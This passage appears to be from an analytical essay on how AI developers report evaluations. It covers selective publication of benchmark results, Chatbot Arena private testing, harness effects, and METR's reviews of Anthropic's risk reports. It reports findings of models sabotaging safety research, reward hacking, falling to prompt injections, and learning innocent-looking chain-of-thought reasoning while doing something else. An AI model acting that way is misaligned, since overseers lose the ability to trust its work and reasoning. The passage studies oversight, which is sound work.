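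Such admissions are more credible than favourable claims because a developer has little reason to invent them. Suppose that half of all new models resist jailbreaks less well than their predecessors, and that developers admit 30% of these regressions but also, through measurement errors, report regressions in 1% of the models that didn't get worse. An admitted regression then has a 97% chance of being real. Suppose also that developers claim "no regression" for 90% of the models that didn't get worse, and for 50% of those that did, perhaps because they picked an easier test. That claim then has only a 64% chance of being true.

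A reader can trust an admission without trusting the rest of the card, though. A company that admits moderate problems might be hiding a worse one, and it may even hope that its candour will discourage people from looking. Admissions that a model is powerful are also ambiguous, as with OpenAI's cybersecurity tier. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for self-improvement. thezvi praised OpenAI for admitting this, but the news would also please some customers and investors, unlike the jailbreak regression.

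Explanations that soften a bad result deserve more scrutiny than the result itself. When one version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader, the part of the test that judges the answers, and the rest to a real regression. That explanation may well be correct, but a company that checks its graders mainly after disappointing scores will miss grading errors that make its models look better than they are.

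### Simula's analysis of an Anthropic card

Developers can also disclose a bad result and still make it easy to miss. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines a card Anthropic published in June 2026. It compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, assessing how transparent each was and how much of it an outsider could verify. The researchers didn't test the models.

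They found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or its own evaluation methods, and others required very large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. OpenAI and Google had similar practices. Anthropic gave more information than either about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, the presence of test material in training data. However, it had stopped publishing some details about contamination.

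Simula's harshest criticism concerned safety regressions. The card included tests by the AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads) and at handling the risk of self-harm. Anthropic reported all of this, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", in Simula's words. Simula considered this the clearest case of Anthropic presenting the model as better than the evidence showed. It found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

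The factor of seven is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which Simula's article doesn't give. A rise from 0.5% to 3.5% would be a warning sign, but one from 10% to 70% would be alarming. Simula also objected to Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

The criticism of the headline seems fair to the extent that most readers stop at the summary. A developer can publish everything and still influence what people learn by choosing what to put first, as in Milgrom's model of a buyer who can take in only some of the data. Specialists who read the whole card can correct for this, as Simula did, but a busy official or customer probably won't.

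### What is usually missing

Developers leave out much of what an outsider would need to check their claims.

| Usually missing | What readers can't judge without it | Likely reason for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether a high score reflects ability or memory | Copyright lawsuits; competition |
| Size, architecture and compute | How much of the progress came from spending more, and so what to expect next | Competition |
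| Prompts and settings of the tests | Whether they would get the same result | Misuse; future models might learn the questions |
| Raw results | Whether the graders were right, and whether a good average hides a few severe failures | Cost; confidentiality |

*Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, does describe GPT-5.2's training data, but in terms that would fit almost any chatbot: public information on the internet, information from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers.

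Mamirov and colleagues add practical reasons why documentation is so uneven. Good documentation takes staff time, and there is no agreed standard for it. Engineers, safety researchers and communications staff also often work separately, so information stays scattered inside the company.

Developers can legitimately worry that future models might learn published test questions, since a test loses its value once models have trained on it. They can address this by publishing a few examples and letting an outside evaluator see the rest.

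Even published scores can be uninformative. thezvi complained that he often couldn't tell what the results in Google's safety report meant, and that Google changed which older model it compared Argon with. Google stated in the shorter model card that the results of red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, "satisfied required launch thresholds". The card doesn't give the thresholds, so readers can learn from this only that Google decided to launch.

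### Late, missing and edited cards

In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer pointed out that the companies had promised the Biden White House they would publish reports on all significant new public releases. Some people argued that this promise didn't require a report on the day of release. Even so, outsiders couldn't tell for weeks whether Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous capabilities.

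The largest developers have become more punctual since then. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated the day they launched. OpenAI promised to publish a card for GPT-6 Astra at launch, and did so on 3 September. It now also documents smaller changes. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update to two existing models, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a further model, GPT-6.1 Terra. If OpenAI had followed this practice earlier, GPT-4.1 would have had at least an addendum.

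Staged releases make it less obvious when a system card is late. Google announced its model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Google was already rolling it out to trusted cyber defenders, with paying customers to follow. Google explained its approach to safety 13 days after the announcement, in a company blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The delay did little harm if the early users were carefully chosen and Google briefed them privately. But people outside the programme had no say in the risks it created for them, and until the post appeared they had less information about those risks.

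Developers also edit their cards after publication. Two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic corrected some mislabelled figures and the description of one result in its card. When it replaced the hidden safeguard, it also removed a footnote about how models with the earlier version behaved. It recorded these changes in a changelog. According to thezvi, OpenAI reworded a passage on self-improvement in the GPT-6.2 card on launch day so that it sounded less certain about what was coming. A critic who quotes a card should therefore keep a copy and note its date.

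### Why length is a poor measure

Google published a 14-page model card for Argon and the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). thezvi welcomed the split, which lets most people read the short document while specialists read the long one. But he found the long one frustrating because it often focused on the wrong details.

A developer can publish a long system card that contains very little about a particular topic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about 28 pages to monitorability, but only about a page to data and training, and its section on internal deployment fits on page 7. The length of the monitorability section may well be justified, since OpenAI used it to document a problem with its own model. But the card's total page count doesn't show how short the other two sections are.

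Much of the text also carries over from one card to the next. thezvi found no meaningful differences between the training section for Mythos 5.2 and earlier ones, and he skips large parts of every card because they contain what he expects. Repetition helps readers notice when a familiar test disappears, but it also means that new evidence about a model may fill only a small part of its card. For CB-2, readers would have learned more from one sentence about what feasibility score would have worried Anthropic than from another 20 pages of results.

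## Choosing which results to publish

A system card that contains only true numbers can still mislead if the developer chose which ones to publish after seeing them. Developers usually have many results to choose from, because they train several versions of a model, test them with different software and settings, and can compare them with any of their older models. Laws against false statements don't help much, because the developer hasn't stated anything false.

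### The best of many results

Test scores vary partly by chance. Suppose a model would answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind correctly, and a benchmark contains 400 of them. The model's score would have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 400), or about 2.3 percentage points, so a score of 68% or 72% would be unremarkable.

Now suppose the developer has ten equally good versions of the model, tests each on a fresh set of 400 questions and publishes only the highest score. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a result exceeds the true value. If the noise follows a bell curve, a single result falls below z with probability Φ(z), and all n results fall below z with probability Φ(z)ⁿ. For n = 10, this probability is one half when Φ(z) = 0.933, which means z = 1.50. So half of the time, the highest of ten results is at least 1.5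 standard deviations too high. The average excess is slightly larger, because a few very high results pull it up:

E = ∫ z × n × φ(z) × Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. For n = 10 the integral is about 1.54, so the published score would be about 3.5 points too high on average.

| Versions tested (n) | Average excess of the best result, in standard deviations | Average published score, if the true value is 70% |
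|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.3% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.5% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 74.6% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 75.2% |

A competitor with a better model (true value 72%) would usually appear behind if it tested once and published the result.

Printing a margin of error doesn't solve the problem. The usual 95% margin here is ±4.5 points. For a single test, the whole range lies above the true value only 2.5% of the time. For the best of ten, it does so 22% of the time (1 − 0.975¹⁰). But a reader who knew that the developer had tested ten versions could simply subtract the 3.5 points. (If all the versions answer the same questions, a lucky draw of questions helps them all equally, and picking the best adds less.)

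Repeated attempts weaken safety tests too. In the earlier example of an evaluation that catches 90% of dangerous models, a pass lowered the chance that the model was dangerous from 10% to about 1%. But if the developer can change the settings and try up to five times, a dangerous model has a 41% chance of passing at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. A reader who sees only the pass should put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 4%.

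### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that uses the gap between two AI models' scores to predict how often one beats the other. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

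*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about 2 million of these battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions under anonymous labels without having to publish the scores. It counted 27 such versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. It found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

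They also tried it themselves. Several of them work at Cohere, which develops competing models, and they submitted two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

How much a company could gain in this way is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two figures from its simulations, about 100 points from testing 10 versions (in the summary) and about 50 points from testing 20 (in the main text). Arena, the company that now runs the leaderboard, replied that the gain was only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it would shrink to zero as new votes came in. Dividing each figure by the average excess for that number of versions gives the spread of scores it implies.

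| Estimate | Versions | Gain | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | about 100 points | 65 points |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | about 50 points | 27 points |
| Arena | 50 | about 11 points | 5 points |

The disagreement is almost entirely about the spread. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixed random noise in the votes with real differences between versions. If one version really is better, a benchmark that helps the developer find and release it is working as intended. This is a strong objection to the larger figures. The margins of error on the identical Aya copies, roughly ±21 points, suggest a standard deviation of about 11 from noise alone. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 21 points. That is enough to pass several competitors on a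 crowded leaderboard, but a 21-point lead over an opponent corresponds to a win rate of only 53%.

New votes also correct the error more slowly than the operators suggest when they say it "quickly goes to zero". If a version gets 3,000 votes before release that are favourable by chance, and 3,000 ordinary ones afterwards, half of the excess remains as long as the early votes still count. The headlines also go to the first ranking, before later votes have corrected it.

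The objection about real differences also depends on people getting the version that scored highly, which didn't happen with Llama 4. Meta's high-ranking entry was a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. The ordinary Maverick later did significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

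Arena rejected the charge of favouritism. It wrote that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It had tested nine for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Arena also stressed that it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison found this disappointing because his main concern was the unpublished scores, which would have shown how often a company failed before it succeeded.

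Private testing can also help a company by giving it users' prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that the experiment didn't measure a gain on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions judged by a language model.

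Arena has since closed some of these gaps. Under a policy published in September 2025, LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough people had voted after the release. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) had added two stricter rules. A developer that wants a score listed at launch, before the model's full public release, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test. Arena also lists the models it has retired, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

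But Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions and withdraw them, and Arena shares the results only with the developer. Readers of the leaderboard therefore don't learn how many versions a company tried. Stricter rules would affect Arena's customers. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it earned revenue by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other companies, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories it works with.

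### The harness, the comparison and the version

A developer that tests only one model still has to choose how to run it. The harness, the software around the model during a test, can affect the score more than luck with the questions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

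Both scores are correct. The score on the standard harness shows how Astra compares with models tested in the same way. The 99.9% score shows what Astra can do with tools built for it, which is closer to what an OpenAI customer might get. Anyone who compares it with a competitor's score on the standard harness is comparing the tools as well as the models.

A developer that wants to advertise a model's skill will look for the best harness, but one that wants to show that a model's dangerous abilities fall short of a threshold has no reason to look hard. Outsiders should want the strongest harness in tests of dangerous abilities, because attackers will build good tools too. If a developer used elaborate software for its coding scores and a bare prompt for its cyberattack scores, that would be a reason for suspicion.

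*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites a finding that changing only the prompt's format can move the same model's accuracy by up to 76 points. That is an extreme case, but it means a developer can have many results to choose from without training a second model.

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon shows how the choice of comparison can make a model look better. thezvi complained that the report switched between comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. He thought this was clearest for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Google could defend either comparison, since 3.8 Flash was newer and 3.1 Pro belonged to its line of larger models, but switching between them makes it easier for a new model to look better. If three models are equally good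 and only noise separates their scores, the new one beats at least one of the older two in two-thirds of the tests, and its developer can choose that comparison each time. thezvi still considered Argon much stronger than 3.8 Flash in almost every way, so the switching probably matters less for the overall verdict than for particular safety properties, where progress was smaller.

The third choice is which version to test. Developers often keep training a model while external evaluators test it, so the evaluators may receive an earlier version than the public does. Their results can then understate or overstate the released model's capabilities. Some early tests of Mythos Preview used a weaker version, and METR's tests of Mythos 5.2 used one that was stronger at AI research. The developer may not intend this mismatch, but if it decides afterwards which evaluators' findings still apply to the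 released model, it can dismiss the bad ones as out of date and keep the good ones. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) therefore records whether a company ran its final safety tests on the version it released, as Anthropic did for biological risks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Where that isn't practical, a developer could rerun a few of the external tests on the final version and publish any differences.

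### Research papers that don't appear

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish research, according to seven current and former researchers. The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than others. Google DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said the company still published hundreds of papers a year and had made the changes to spare researchers from working on papers that wouldn't be approved.

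WIRED reported in December 2025, citing four people, that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the company in September, wrote in a parting message that his team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions and not only publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesperson said the team's work was rigorous and covered possible disruptions as well as benefits.

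Both reports rely heavily on anonymous sources, and outsiders can't count the papers that never appeared. Still, the alleged practices differ in how much they would mislead readers. An embargo on every paper about a topic delays good and bad news alike, so it leaves readers less informed but not biased. If a company withholds a paper because its findings are unfavorable, readers of the remaining papers will think too well of the company's products. Approving topics before the work starts prevents a company from selecting papers by their results, but a company that can guess a result can still steer its researchers away from the topic. Outsiders also won't notice that a study was never begun, though they may notice when a familiar test is missing from a system card.

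### Ways to close off the choices

A developer can give up most of these choices by publishing, before the final round of testing, which tests it will run, on which version, with which harness, how many times and against which older models. Google, for example, could have named 3.1 Pro as the comparison for every test of Argon. If the developer later needed another test, it could add one and label it as an addition. But a developer can also run the tests privately, see which ones its model passes, and only then announce its plan. An advance plan is therefore more convincing if an outside evaluator picks some of the tests or keeps the questions secret until the final version is ready.

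Reporting every run deals directly with the best-of-many effect. Singh and colleagues proposed that Chatbot Arena permanently publish the score of every version a company submits and set a public limit, such as three private versions at a time. The limit alone would only partly help. The top score among three equally good versions is still 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, compared with 2.00 among 27, and a company could submit another three the next month. If all the scores are public, readers can see the average and correct for the selection. Companies may object that scores of unreleased versions would reveal their plans, but they could publish those scores under anonymous labels once the final model is out.

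Readers also need to know how each published result was obtained. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collected 22 model and system cards, totalling about 476,000 words, but still found the models hard to compare. Companies often ran different tests, or ran the same test with different tools, subsets of tasks or amounts of reasoning.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for making such differences visible. It gathers published results from many sources and classifies each score by benchmark family, any composite index it belongs to, specific benchmark, subset of questions and scoring rule. A score of 99.4% on "MATH", for example, is identified as the model's accuracy on one subset of one version of that test. The system also shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is,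 whether the developer or somebody else reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable.

Reuel and colleagues analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no other score to compare it with. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. This last figure is the most worrying because it suggests that many of the scores reported by only one party would also change if someone else ran the test.

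An Evaluation Card can show that two scores came from different harnesses or that a developer left out its settings, but it can't show a score that nobody published. Reuel and colleagues wanted to use only information that already appears in published documents, so they deliberately left promises made before a test to separate registration systems. Their cards therefore complement a rule requiring developers to report every run, but can't replace it.

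The remaining option is for somebody else to run the comparison. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which applies the same 17 benchmarks to models from many developers and publishes the results. The developer chooses neither the test nor the harness, and can't hide a bad score. In a test of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. But prompt injections succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested. If Google had chosen one of these tests to publish, it would presumably have chosen the second.

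Gray Swan says that it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. However, it also sells private evaluations to the companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them tests before release, and its *Latest News* names Anthropic and OpenAI as users. Models from these two companies had the seven best results for reward hacking. Their models may just be better, and nothing suggests that Gray Swan favoured its customers, but a company that has paid for similar tests may also have had more chances to train against them. Partnership evidently doesn't guarantee a good score, since Nvidia, which helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, had the worst result for prompt injections, at 94.3%.

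The tracker has other limits. Its reward-hacking figures come from only 25 scenarios. Gray Swan can't run public tests on a model until it has access, so the results usually come too late to influence the decision to release. Independent rankings can also conflict. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's reward-hacking tests, but in October Arena had placed it among the highest scorers in an "alignment index" based on 90,000 real sessions in which models carried out tasks for users. The two measure different things, since most real tasks don't have a flawed scoring system to exploit, so both results may be right. But as independent rankings multiply, a developer can choose which to quote.

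## Outside reviewers and redacted reports

Gray Swan can test a model without the developer's help once the model is on sale, but it can't see how the developer trains its models or uses them internally. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its claims about training or internal use, without publishing all its evidence, can show the evidence to an outside reviewer and let the reviewer publish a verdict. The public then has to trust the reviewer, which is usually easier than trusting the developer, though how much easier depends on what the reviewer and the developer have agreed.

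### Five powers

Such an agreement divides up five powers:

- to pick the reviewer;
- to grant access to documents, staff and models;
- to set the method, including the questions;
- to block or edit the publication;
- to tell the public that the published version leaves something out.

A developer that chooses its own reviewer can choose a lenient one, and a reviewer that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR, a non-profit evaluator that has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, takes no payment for this work. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations, but AI companies have given it access to models and free usage, which it also uses for research and engineering. This is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee would be, but METR could do much less if companies stopped inviting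 it.

Access and method determine what a reviewer can find. A reviewer who only checks the developer's argument can spot errors in it but may miss a risk that the developer did not address.

If a developer blocks a critical review, the public can't tell whether a review took place. The power to edit is worse, because the developer can turn a critical review into a mild one. Readers of a favourable review then can't tell whether the reviewer wrote it that way.

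The fifth power affects how far readers can trust every report. If one report in five lacks important evidence, readers have to doubt all five unless reviewers are allowed to say which one it is.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full report, the redacted version it planned to publish, an internal review and samples of its test data. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had modified the model to quietly reduce an ability covered by Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy and AI research.

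METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure is a concern because it can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning while doing something else. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible.

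METR could check only some of what Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to the list, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power that went into the newer models, and it couldn't publish the answers.

Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions by four criteria:

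- their nature and scope;
- whether the publicly stated reasons were good ones;
- whether they balanced the company's interests reasonably against the public's interest in transparency;
- whether they concealed anything that mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small and, on balance, justified. Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers knew the rest of the text was complete. Only the redacted details about computing power and the differences between models mattered to METR's assessment. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise them, and the final report described some of the differences.

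A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to read METR's review before publication. The only protection for METR's conclusions was its informal understanding that Anthropic would check the review solely for confidential information. Anthropic asked for no changes.

For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published two reviews in March, one of the 11 February version and one of the version Anthropic had revised by 3 March, and explained how the reviews differed. This is good practice, because publishing only a review of the corrected report hides how many problems the developer had overlooked. In the full document, METR (2026) listed five redactions in footnotes and gave its opinion of the reasons for each.

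METR's next review was harsher. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May METR responded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because few people took part, the answer options were too coarse and earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. And its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it, which became the main issue a few months later.

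METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. A headline like "outside reviewer agrees with Anthropic" would have been accurate, but it would have made Anthropic's argument seem stronger than it was.

A report can also withhold a lot without containing any redactions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redaction in that section. Yet the section depended heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, which the public saw only in summary. METR didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest. Judged by redactions alone, the report would seem more open than the 2025 sabotage report.

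### Different terms at different companies

METR has also reviewed models from OpenAI, and it could describe what it had removed from the evaluation of GPT-5 it published in 2025. Replying to a question on the forum LessWrong, Sato said the removed material included details of OpenAI's answers to METR's list of assumptions, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions. OpenAI later ran a pilot whose reviewers could not disclose redactions. Under terms like these, even if the reviewers are honest, a reader can't tell a complete report from one that lacks its most important evidence.

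Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to let METR assess the risks from AI agents inside their companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could redact information but had no right to approve the report. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A company could also leave the exercise silently, so outsiders couldn't have distinguished one that left after seeing a critical draft from one that never joined.

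On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced closer access for the AI evaluator METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

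By then METR was already finishing another project at Anthropic under older terms, an assessment of how much AI speeds up the company's research.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | Who grants access | Who sets the method | Power to block or edit | Who may disclose redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, but it reviewed Anthropic's argument | Anthropic could read the text first; it changed nothing | METR |
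| Frontier Risk Report, February–March 2026 | METR ran it; companies chose to join | Each company | METR | Companies could redact or leave, but not veto | METR, when the redaction was highly relevant |
| Assessment of research speed, August–October 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, which could refuse requests | METR | Anthropic could redact anything non-public except the main conclusions | METR |
| METR staff inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, at employee level | METR | No prior approval; limited redactions | Unclear |

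METR controls the method in most of these arrangements, but the developer always decides whom to invite and can always remove something from the report. In its October 2026 announcement, Anthropic gives up more control than it did in earlier agreements, mainly by narrowing what it may remove.

### The August report in two versions

If AI helps a company build better AI, dangerous abilities could appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy therefore sets a threshold for accelerated progress in AI research. Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and METR made several statements about whether the acceleration had reached a factor of 2.

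| Date (2026) | Document | Who could read it | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report, public version | Everyone | Significantly faster, but not by a factor of 2 |
| August | Risk report, private version | METR | Just under 2; more than 2 is plausible |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Everyone | At least 1.5 |
| 2 November | First amendment to the public investor filing | Everyone | The company may soon reach the threshold |
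| 5 November | METR's assessment | Everyone, with redactions | Around 2; main benchmark estimate 1.9 |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Everyone | Benchmark estimate 1.88; threshold not reached |
| 10 November | Further amendment to the investor filing | Everyone | Threshold reached, because of what the company expects |

Anthropic published its August risk report on 14 August. The report covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high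 than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

According to Brinsa, METR's own calculation from the private figures put one leading indicator at 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL reported that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, which was below 2, but it would also have been true if the factor had been 1.1. A reader who had thought every value between 1 and 3 was equally likely would expect about 1.5 after reading that the factor was below 2. A factor of 1.5 means 18 months' worth of progress at the old rate in one year, while 1.97 means almost 24 months' worth. Anthropic could have prevented this mistake by writing "probably a little under 2, possibly more", without revealing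 anything about how it trains its models.

The public wording also hid Anthropic's uncertainty about whether it had reached the threshold. This is arguably worse than being vague about the number, since a company is supposed to act differently once it crosses a threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors on the day of publication that the company didn't yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. That fairly summarized the public version, but someone who had read the private one would hardly have put it so plainly.

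### METR's assessment

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November together with its review of the August report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's description of what it received: benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, internal analyses and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models for this project, so it depended on Anthropic's records.

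METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. It compares two rates:

acceleration = AECI points gained per month since October 2025 ÷ points gained per month before

The estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic's models gain in one year what used to take about 23 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR had included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

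The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on the rate of progress in the earlier period. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 12.5 points a year, the acceleration would be only about 1.5. METR thought that Anthropic's early growth might have been unusually low.

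METR also had informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers. Even if the estimates were right, the company as a whole would speed up much less. If AI made 60% of the work of building a model 12 times as fast and the rest no faster, the whole process would be 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 12), or about 2.2, times as fast.

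Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

According to thezvi, METR had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. This makes its conclusion somewhat more credible, because it evidently changed its mind after seeing the evidence. But readers can't check whether that evidence would have persuaded them.

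### A card and an investor filing

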